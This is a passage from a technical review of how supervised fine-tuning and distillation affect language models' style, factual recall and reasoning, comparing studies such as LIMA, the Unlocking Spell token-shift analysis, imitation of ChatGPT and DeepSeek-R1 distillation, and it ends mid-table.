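This happens because every demonstration is correct, so the model can always lower its loss by separating the two answers further. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) describes a similar pattern. Under certain conditions on the data, the score differences among tokens that follow a given context settle at finite values set by their frequencies, while the differences between those tokens and tokens that never follow it keep growing. If a teacher answers a question with "Yes" 99 times as often as "Correct", and never with "No", the ideal difference between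 the scores of "Yes" and "Correct" is log 99, or about 4.6, but the ideal difference between "Yes" and "No" has no limit. In the simulation, the style drift remained at the end, but the semantic part had become larger.

Recovery also depends on the shared rule, because each new example teaches the distinction the old task needs. An answer about tax does not teach a language model the date of a battle, so a fact lost during fine-tuning may not come back. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a case with no such overlap. It represents a model's behaviour as a mixture of several bell curves and fits the mixture, as SFT would, to data from only some of the curves. The best fit gives the other curves a weight of exactly zero, so the loss is permanent.

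Results of this kind depend heavily on the model chosen. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues compared the objectives of SFT and reinforcement learning on a single bell curve. For the same gain on the new task, SFT lost slightly less of the old behaviour (0.64 against 0.70). With several bell curves, reinforcement learning lost less.

### Perfectly uniform data

Suppose a teacher has only one phrase for each answer, "Yes" or "No". The favourite phrase for each answer then has probability 1, so Δρ is zero and Theorem 3 does not apply.

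Such data cause no errors in this model under population updates with small steps. Liang and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the result follows from symmetry. Prompts with a given z are as common as prompts with −z, so swapping the two answers and reversing the sign of z leaves the training problem unchanged. "Yes" and "No" therefore gain the same weight along μ, and these gains cancel when the model compares the two tokens. If the teacher in the worked example also writes "No" 99% of the time when the answer is no, the same training step gives "Yes" a score of 0.17 and "No" a score of 0.27, so the model correctly answers "No".

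The harm in Theorem 3 comes from a difference in style between the two answers, not from uniformity itself. Varied data therefore don't always prevent damage. If a developer starts with perfectly uniform data and rewords only the "no" answers, Δρ becomes positive and errors appear. Rewording both kinds of answer to the same degree avoids this.

The experiment that motivated the proof suggests that uniform data may not be safe in a real network, which the symmetry argument doesn't rule out. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. In fine-tuning, any label with the same parity as the digit in the image counted as correct. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. In each dataset, the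 preference for particular labels was equally strong for even and odd digits, yet SFT on either caused more forgetting about the clothing than reinforcement learning did.

This damage must have arisen in another way, since the clothing images did not share the even-or-odd rule and the network's hidden layers could change. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried correct labels that stayed as close as possible to the network's own predictions, and the network forgot even less after SFT on these labels than after reinforcement learning. The original training had picked at random among the correct labels, so the network's own predictions were probably varied too. This test, like the one with teachers that chose evenly, therefore does not show whether variety or familiarity protected the old knowledge.

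### How far the proof extends to language models

The proof covers only single-token answers, so "Yes", "Correct" and "No" all compete for the same position. In a longer answer, style and content mostly fall on different tokens, so learning a style could usually damage a fact only by changing internal weights that both depend on. Liang and colleagues exclude this kind of damage by assumption, because they hold the prompt representations fixed. Nothing in their model corresponds to the size of a language model, so the proof doesn't show whether small models are affected more.

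*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related proof for shallow transformers, a simple kind of nonlinear network, on questions with several correct solution methods. SFT on data that cover too few methods does worse than reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems, and covering more methods closes the gap. But a solution method is part of an answer's content, so this result supports varying the content of training data more than varying its style.

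Extending Theorem 3 to a full training run would be risky even in a model with the right structure, because its proof extrapolates from the direction of the first step and so guarantees the result only for a short interval. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a similar extrapolation on language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It accurately predicted small changes in the models' preference for correct answers at a low learning rate (correlations of 0.974 to 0.998), but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest for which they had checked the extrapolation.

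## The superficial alignment hypothesis and comparisons of token choices

Researchers have also compared real language models before and after fine-tuning. Much of this work concerns the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed. The hypothesis is that a model acquires knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Alignment, meaning here training the model to act as an assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

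### The LIMA experiment

If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves. They chose questions on many subjects but kept the answers similar in style. For instance, they left out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, and began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question.

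Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, in 65%. LIMA tended to do better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca.

LIMA's training data had a uniform style and varied content, which closely matches the kind of dataset people commonly blame for lost knowledge. The experiment shows that a model fine-tuned on such data can give answers people like. But we can't tell from people's preferences whether the model lost any facts, and LIMA is far larger than the small models this report covers.

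Zhou and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered for quality and style or unfiltered. The model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher on a six-point scale of helpfulness. Because the filters changed quality and style together, this result doesn't show that uniform style helped.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

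Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the changes directly, one token at a time. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the tuned model a question and record its answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model (the version before fine-tuning) the question and the answer up to that point.
3. Rank all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities, and find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.

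A position is "unshifted" if the base model ranks the tuned model's chosen token first, "marginal" if it ranks the token second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks the token lower. In an answer about the creators of Superman, for example, the tuned model continued "two American comic book" with "artists", which it gave a probability of 48%. The base model gave "artists" 13% and ranked it third, behind "writers" at 58%, so the position is marginal.

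Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 5% to 8% of positions were shifted, or 10 to 16 tokens in a 200-token answer. Two of the tuned models were trained with SFT alone, and the third with both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) also reports small shifts after LoRA tuning.

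The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank", "However", "Here" and the start of "Remember", along with words that introduce refusals, such as "sorry". Most words that carried facts were unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the same style without any training. They gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style, and GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Mistral-7B with this prompt scored 4.50 for factual accuracy, compared with 4.29 for its fine-tuned version. Llama-2-7B with the prompt scored 4.16, slightly below the 4.26 of its fine-tuned version. Because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, a developer can use one to get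 much of an assistant's style with no risk of forgetting.

### What the hypothesis implies about lost knowledge

In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes only style. If so, a model would keep its knowledge however uniform the training answers were, and the second of the four propositions, that the style update damages old knowledge, would be false. This form of the hypothesis therefore cannot be used to explain a loss of knowledge.

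A weaker form of the hypothesis, that models learn style first and from few examples, supports only the first proposition, that style dominates the update. The wording in *LIMA* is closer to this weaker form than it may appear, because it concerns where a model's knowledge comes from, and a model could learn everything it knows in pretraining and still lose some of it later. Lin and colleagues support the hypothesis but also describe what looks like forgetting. When they asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B said it had not, while the base model, with their prompt, correctly answered that the company became Meta Platforms in October 2021. One question is weak evidence of forgetting, especially since the prompts differed, but the example shows that the researchers saw no conflict between mostly stylistic changes and some lost facts.

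Larger comparisons don't show a consistent loss. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) tested LLaMA-7B and ten versions of it, each fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset. The base model correctly completed 71.8% of factual statements, such as where a person was born. The tuned versions scored between 69.6% and 73.6%, and the one trained on Alpaca scored 72.5%. All ten did better than the base model on MMLU, probably in part because they followed the question format better. These averages could hide some forgotten facts if the models improved on other questions, but they are evidence against a large general loss from training on one teacher's answers.

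### Gains that continue after the format is learned

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested whether a small number of examples is enough for fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance kept rising as a power law, in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case.

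They also sorted Llama-3-8B's wrong answers by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. This is good evidence that models learn format first, and it shows that fine-tuning continues to improve the content of answers afterwards.

In another test, they trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the other model's in 0.24%. An assistant can therefore score well on the kind of preference comparison that *LIMA* relied on because of its style, even when its answers are wrong.

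Fine-tuning can add facts too. Raghavendra and colleagues trained the same base model on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. This contradicts a strict reading of the hypothesis, but 100 facts are very few compared with what a model learns in pretraining, so the result is consistent with the claim that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" at that stage. The experiment didn't test whether the model still knew older facts.

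Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning is superficial. They trained only a base model's output layer, which turns the final internal representation into a score for each token, to imitate the fine-tuned model. With Llama-2, this recovered all of the improvement on safety tests, an average of 78% of it on a truthfulness test and 58% on GSM8K. The rest presumably depends on changes deeper in the network. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), a study of token patterns, also argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier comparisons suggested.

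### A definition based on program length

These studies disagree partly because they use "superficial" to mean different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the original hypothesis left "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined. Critics could therefore take it to mean that a few examples are enough to bring a model to its best performance, and then show that this is false.

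Their alternative starts with a task T, which consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches this level:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's weights θ without counting their length. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise require a long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

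Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of LoRA weights, and recorded the length and score of each. No general method can find the shortest program, so the recorded lengths are upper bounds. On GSM8K, the three base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems without such a program, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of similar length raised Olmo3-7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

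Reaching each model's best score took much more information. On GSM8K, it took about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) for Olmo3-7B and about 50 billion bits for the smaller SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. The latter is roughly enough to store a complete new set of SmolLM3's weights. Small models may need more extensive changes to perform at their best, but two models from different families are weak evidence, and shorter programs may achieve the same scores.

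The new definition is consistent with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, because higher performance can require more information. But it no longer distinguishes style from content. A new date takes only a few dozen bits to write down, so learning it would be as superficial under this definition as learning a greeting.

The definition considers only performance on the target task, so a short program can still do a lot of damage to old knowledge. For example, an instruction to answer "No" to every question takes a few bytes but would ruin a model's answers about most old facts. The complexity measurements help explain why fine-tuning requires few resources, but they are not evidence that it is harmless.

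### Which layers change

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representations of OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and of Mistral-7B, with those of versions that had been through SFT but no later stage of training. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the attention weights of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

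A network selects its next token in its final layers, so one would expect this pattern if fine-tuning mostly changed the choice of words. But Zhao, Gong and colleagues argue that new information overwrites old information in these layers, which makes them the main site of catastrophic forgetting. If so, a developer could protect old knowledge by training only the middle layers.

Their evidence for this is weak. They applied LoRA to different groups of layers in the 13-billion-parameter model and measured perplexity on two sets of assistant prompts. On one set, perplexity was 14.54 after training the middle layers, 14.65 after training the last layers and 14.70 after training all of them. These differences are about 1%, and perplexity on instructions doesn't measure factual recall. In another experiment, they swapped blocks of layers between the tuned and untuned models. In their main example,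 this changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The study gives better evidence about learning a new skill. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K when LoRA trained only a fifth of its layers, near the middle, and 28% when it trained all of them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Improving a model's mathematical ability therefore seems to require changes before the final layers, as Chen and colleagues also found.

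### Small shifts with large effects

Counting shifted tokens can badly understate how much an answer has changed, because the base model always continues the tuned model's text. Suppose the tuned model begins its answer about Facebook with "No". The most natural continuation is that the company kept its name, so the base model may rank every later word of the false answer first. "No" is probably among the base model's top three choices for a yes-or-no question, which would make it a marginal position. The whole answer could then be wrong without containing any shifted tokens. To detect this, researchers have to let each model write its own answer from the beginning and check whether it is correct.

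*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much a few tokens can affect accuracy by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions. The team then had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model at some positions where the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or less than 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's lowered its accuracy to 8%.

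Most of the substituted base-model tokens looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the originals. Even the first few substitutions had a measurable effect, because each one changed the text the model continued from. The experiment tested reasoning rather than recall, but it shows that two models can agree on nearly every token and still differ greatly in how often they are right. *Sparse but Critical* also reports that SFT changed predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

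Even a purely stylistic token can affect content. In an example from Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning changed the first token of a solution from a heading mark to "To", which began a step-by-step calculation. The base model had instead added up the wrong numbers. Later in the same solution, where the correct total was $694, the base model's first choice for the opening digit was 8. Counting differing tokens gives that digit the same weight as a change from "is" to "was".

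The method also cannot detect facts that the tuned model leaves out, because it examines only the words in that model's answer. Recall can change inside a network while accuracy stays much the same. In all ten tuned models that Fierro and colleagues examined, the internal representation of a subject, such as a person's name, contained more related information than in the base model. But in some of them, the attention layers retrieved the final answer less often, and these models answered less consistently when the researchers reworded a question.

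## What studies of imitation models observed

Comparisons of token choices show which words fine-tuning changes, but not whether the answers are correct. Two studies of fine-tuned models, from 2023 and 2024, also checked the answers. In both, the student models easily picked up the style of their training answers but often got the facts wrong. This pattern is a large part of the evidence for the common explanation.

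### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues built their imitation models from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. The broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

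About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More training data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model raised them.

The models quickly picked up ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA gave a list 13% of the time. The tuned models did so 50% of the time after 20 million tokens of training and 81% after 150 million. When ChatGPT answered the same questions a second time, it gave a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% in the first 20 million tokens and then levelled off.

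Accuracy did not improve in the same way. Training on ShareGPT-Mix raised none of the scores on MMLU, Natural Questions or HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and it lowered some of them. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%, the results were:

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10% | 15% |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

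One example in the paper is a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning technique. The answers from ChatGPT and the imitation model both contain an overview, a list and a final paragraph that begins "Overall". ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. The imitation model's answer includes the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic.

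### A narrow dataset that raised factual accuracy

The last row of the table comes from a second dataset. Gudibande and colleagues built it by repeatedly showing ChatGPT five question-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and asking for similar ones, until they had 6,000 new pairs with answers only a few words long. Training on these pairs raised the smaller LLaMA model's accuracy by 5 points and the larger one's by 7 points.

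The common explanation does not easily account for this result. ChatGPT wrote both datasets, and the short answers were probably more uniform, since ShareGPT-Mix included code, fiction, business advice and several languages. If uniform style were enough to damage existing knowledge, the short answers should have lowered the score too.

Exact-match scoring favours a model that has practised three-word answers over one trained on long conversations, so scores could rise without the models learning many new facts and fall without their losing any. Gudibande and colleagues similarly suspect that the losses come from a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Example questions in the test prompt would have reduced this problem by showing the models the short format. But one part of the paper describes the test as including three examples and another describes it as including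 none, so it is hard to say how much of the 7-point drop was due to format.

### Which words LoRA and full fine-tuning change

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. Their models included Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and several sizes of Llama-2. They used five instruction datasets, two of them written by people, and checked how the base model ranked the tokens that each tuned model produced.

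With LoRA, the largest changes came in the first 5% of each sentence, in words such as "However" and "typically". The base model would have written most of the rest the same way. Full fine-tuning changed all kinds of words throughout the sentence.

GPT-4 then graded the answers for factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. After training on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7B scored 3.42 with LoRA and 2.07 with full fine-tuning. It scored 3.48 after LoRA training on only 1,000 examples from Tulu, a larger mixed collection, better than the 3.35 it scored after full fine-tuning on all 326,000.

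Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge, but their scores support a narrower claim because the study compares two tuned models with each other, not with the same model before training. They also used one learning rate for both methods. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the rate may have been too high for the full runs. Full fine-tuning on 1,000 Tulu examples scored only 2.13, well below the score for 326,000. If each additional example removed some old knowledge, the larger dataset should have produced the lower score.

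### Tracing false statements to the training data

Ghosh and colleagues also looked for the source of the false statements. Four experts marked phrases in the models' answers that were untrue or did not help answer the question. A text search found about 72% of the marked phrases in the fine-tuning data. The experts then read the training examples that contained these phrases and judged whether the model had borrowed each phrase from an example about a related idea.

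They found such a source in the training data for 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases from fully fine-tuned models, and for 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. One model, asked about the largest and shortest words in English, took parts of its answer from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Another, asked what causes the northern lights, instead described where to see them, as a training example had done.

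Ren and Sutherland suggested that training on one answer also raises the probability of similar answers to other questions, which would lead to this kind of borrowing. The borrowing fits less well with the idea that style crowds out content, because these students had learned specific content from their training data and used it in the wrong place. The errors also did not require a single teacher, since people wrote both datasets in this test, LIMA and Dolly.

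The percentages depend on the experts' judgement. A stronger test would be to remove the suspected example, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. It would also help to know how often *correct* phrases have a similar source in the data, since any model trained on thousands of answers will share many phrases with them. The experts reworded some questions to avoid the idea that the questions shared with the training example. Some of the new wordings did not lead to a correct answer, but others did, and in those cases the model must still have known the fact.

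### How a long style leads to invented facts

The style of the training answers can also make a model produce more false statements without changing what it knows. Suppose a model can reliably give three facts about a subject and has an even chance of being right about any others. It makes no mistakes if it has learned to write three-point answers. But if every training answer had eight points, it learns to give eight too, and gets two or three of the extra five wrong. A confident tone in the training answers makes this worse, because the model also learns not to write "I'm not sure about the rest".

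The answers in the LIMA dataset are long and detailed. To test the effect of this, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 remove everything that was not needed to answer the question. Models trained on the shortened answers made up less information. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA, average scores rose from 2.94 to 3.16 for factual accuracy and from 2.89 to 3.70 for helpfulness, but fell slightly for depth, from 2.17 to 2.08.

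Shorter answers leave less room for error, but they don't add facts that the model lacks. When asked to explain probability, the model trained on long answers wrote that the Greek letter π usually denotes it, while the model trained on short answers gave a vague but harmless definition. Both gave false answers when asked how the US states got their names. The long answer derived Oregon from the river Orinoco and Idaho from the potato, and the short one gave 1845 as the year New Amsterdam became New York.

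This mechanism is easy to confuse with forgetting. Long answers contain more false statements after fine-tuning, which may suggest that the model has lost knowledge, but closed-book questions with one-word answers would show no loss.

The shortened dataset is also the closest thing in the two studies to an experiment on uniformity, and its result runs against the common explanation. A single model had rewritten answers from many different people, which presumably made them more alike, yet factual accuracy rose. Because the answers also became shorter and contained fewer factual claims, the comparison is better evidence about length than about uniformity.

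### Other explanations for the losses

Neither study compared the same student model trained on the same facts in one style and in several, so the lower scores could have come from another difference between the training runs.

The learning rate is one possible cause of the lost knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues raised it steadily over the first 1,000 steps to a peak of 0.002, with each weight's update scaled to the size of the weight. Their batches held 32 blocks of up to 2,048 tokens. With full blocks, 20 million tokens would last about 305 steps, and training would have ended before the rate reached a third of its peak. Training on 150 million tokens would have lasted about 2,300 steps, more than half of them after the rate had peaked. The models that saw more of ChatGPT's style therefore probably trained at higher rates too, and a high rate can cause forgetting with any kind of data.

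New facts in the training data are another possible explanation. ChatGPT had much more factual knowledge than LLaMA, so many of its answers must have contained facts that LLaMA had never learned. Gudibande and colleagues warn that imitating a model with more knowledge may train a student model to guess. This could happen whether or not the answers share a style.

The questions in ShareGPT-Mix were varied, so a narrow range of subjects is unlikely to have caused the losses. But the effects of the teacher's style, its unfamiliar facts, the length of its answers and the training settings still can't be separated.

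### Copying a teacher's reasoning

Since 2024, imitation has worked much better for mathematics and code. The main change is that the student now copies a long chain of reasoning from the teacher, which may include checks, false starts and corrections, instead of a polished answer. The best-known early example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the company DeepSeek trained a large reasoning model with reinforcement learning and then used its output to improve smaller models.

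The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the results. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024 and 83.9% in MATH-500, another set of competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% and 92.8%. Two models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base using reinforcement learning without a teacher solved only 43.3% and 36.7% of AIME 2024. Scores have since risen. A 4-billion-parameter student in *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) solved 97.3% of MATH-500 and 70.3% of AIME 2025.

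Much of this gain does not depend on correct content. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) wrote artificial reasoning that copied the structure and vocabulary of successful examples. Student models trained on it did about as well as those trained on real reasoning, and performance improved even when the artificial reasoning led to a wrong answer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes that companies use this effect defensively, by altering the style of a model's reasoning so that competitors gain less from copying it.

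In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how much correct answers matter. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They then trained one set of students on the correct solutions and another on the wrong ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

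The number of different problems also made little difference. Training on 500 problems with up to 128 solutions each gave almost the same results as training on 16,000 problems with up to four each. Yu and colleagues conclude that student models mainly learn how to work through problems, for example by dividing them into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and apply this to knowledge they already have.

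Some of this is content rather than style, since a solution with a wrong final answer may contain one arithmetic slip and twenty sound steps. The result does show that a student can benefit from the features its training answers share even when it learns little from their particular facts. According to the averaging argument, training should favour shared features, and in this case those features were useful.

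Training on data from a single teacher did not cause a general decline in the students in this experiment. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 34.9% to 42.3% after training on the correct solutions and to 40.4% after training on the wrong ones. Because students could reason before choosing an option, their scores may have improved even if they lost some facts.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found a limit to what a student gains from reasoning patterns alone. They distinguished accuracy, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, which they measured by whether any of 256 attempts succeeded. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

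1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

Kim and colleagues trained a small student only on the teacher's solutions to problems that the student could already sometimes solve. The student's accuracy rose, but its capability did not. It got better at the easier problems and worse at the hardest. DeepSeek's own distilled model improved on both measures, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in its training data. But that model reportedly learned from 800,000 responses, so the amount of training could also explain the difference.

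*Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* also found that students can copy superficial features of reasoning. Across its 14 models, the teachers' reasoning effort tracked how hard people found a problem, with a correlation of 0.64. The distilled students wrote at similar length but did not preserve this relationship.

### Factual recall after reasoning distillation

Reasoning distillation has had worse effects on factual recall. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models and their starting models on two sets of factual questions, without giving them any documents. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and SimpleQA contains obscure ones chosen because GPT-4 had trouble with them. Another language model graded the answers, so a correct answer could count even if its wording was unexpected.

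| Starting model | Training | TriviaQA before → after | SimpleQA before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 63.2% → 47.2% | 7.2% → 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 64.3% → 58.6% | 5.1% → 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 60.6% → 62.3% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| MiMo-7B | Reinforcement learning | 45.4% → 15.5% | 4.9% → 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 54.5% → 34.4% | 5.3% → 5.9% |

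The distilled Llama-3.1-8B gave a quarter fewer correct answers on TriviaQA than its base model. The common explanation predicts this kind of loss, and exact-match scoring can't be the cause. But the two models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost even more on TriviaQA, and they learned from their own attempts, with no teacher's style to copy.

Yao and colleagues also found that models in both groups often repeated the same faulty reasoning in different words. Those trained only with reinforcement learning sometimes gave a final answer that contradicted their reasoning. After comparing how far each training method had moved the weights, the researchers concluded that catastrophic forgetting alone could not explain the errors. Models given distillation-style training and then reinforcement learning did slightly better on both tests than the non-reasoning models they were compared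 with.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also reports that models made more false statements on three other benchmarks after training on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. In a manual check of 200 errors from one of these benchmarks, most came from a wrong reasoning step. Such a step can produce a false answer even when the model could have recalled the right one directly.

Long reasoning does not in itself harm recall. *Thinking to Recall* (March 2026) tested models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. It reports that the models recalled more facts with reasoning on, mainly because writing down related facts made the right answer easier to reach. The low scores of some distilled students must therefore come from how they learned to reason, or from other changes to their weights during training.

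A controlled comparison by Huan, Li and colleagues, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), at first seems to show much greater damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on mathematics solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13% to 52%, but its average on four tests that require little reasoning fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems instead raised the AIME score to 55.7% and the four-test average to 53.2%.

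Those four tests cover questions about a supplied passage, common sense about time, instruction following and the detection of false statements, and none of them measures stored knowledge directly. The distilled model scored 2.3% on detecting false statements. Guessing yes or no would get about half of those questions right, so the model almost certainly did not answer in the form the test required. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning for a specialized field, with TriviaQA accuracy falling from 65% to 44% while MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

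### How far the "false promise" still holds

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation improves style but does little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Results on mathematics and code have since overturned their conclusion about coding and problem solving. They had acknowledged that a stronger base model or a very large amount of imitation data could close the gap, and DeepSeek's student models had both. They also found that imitating one narrow skill worked far better than imitating everything, and long reasoning about problems with checkable answers is a fairly narrow skill.

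Their conclusion has held up better for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many obscure facts models of different sizes can recall, and separated this knowledge from procedural ability such as reasoning. Newer training methods have steadily improved the procedural ability of models of a given size, but the study found no detectable improvement over time in recall of obscure facts at a fixed number of parameters. A student model with 4 billion parameters can therefore outperform much larger models at mathematics and still recall far fewer facts.

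## Experiments that vary style and hold content close to fixed

Li and colleagues rewrote a student model's training answers in one style, and the student improved in most of their comparisons. Their study is the strongest evidence against the common explanation that a uniform style harms the student, although they mainly tested the tasks they had trained it for and hardly tested what it knew before.

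### Three answers to every question

Li and colleagues began with 10,000 coding questions from Stack Exchange and the 1,000 LIMA examples, all with human-written answers. They prompted a chat model to rewrite each answer, keeping the meaning but writing as if it had never seen the original. The same model also answered each question without seeing the human answer.

These versions separate the two components of the study's broad definition of style: linguistic form and instructional surprisal, which is how unexpected an answer's ideas are. Rewriting makes the form more uniform but should leave the surprisal as varied as before. Direct answers are more uniform in both. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers dropped questions where rewriting had changed the perplexity too much, leaving 944 coding questions and 407 general ones.

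They used LoRA to train CodeLlama-7B on the coding answers and Llama-3-8B on the general ones. Pass@1 is the share of programming problems a model solves in one attempt, averaged here over Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to GPT-4's, corrected for length.

| Training answers | CodeLlama-7B, Pass@1 | Llama-3-8B, win rate |
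|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.56% | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, rewritten | 29.82% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, direct | 31.00% | 5.67% |
| Llama-2-70B, rewritten | 29.82% | 3.96% |
| Llama-2-70B, direct | 30.89% | 6.25% |
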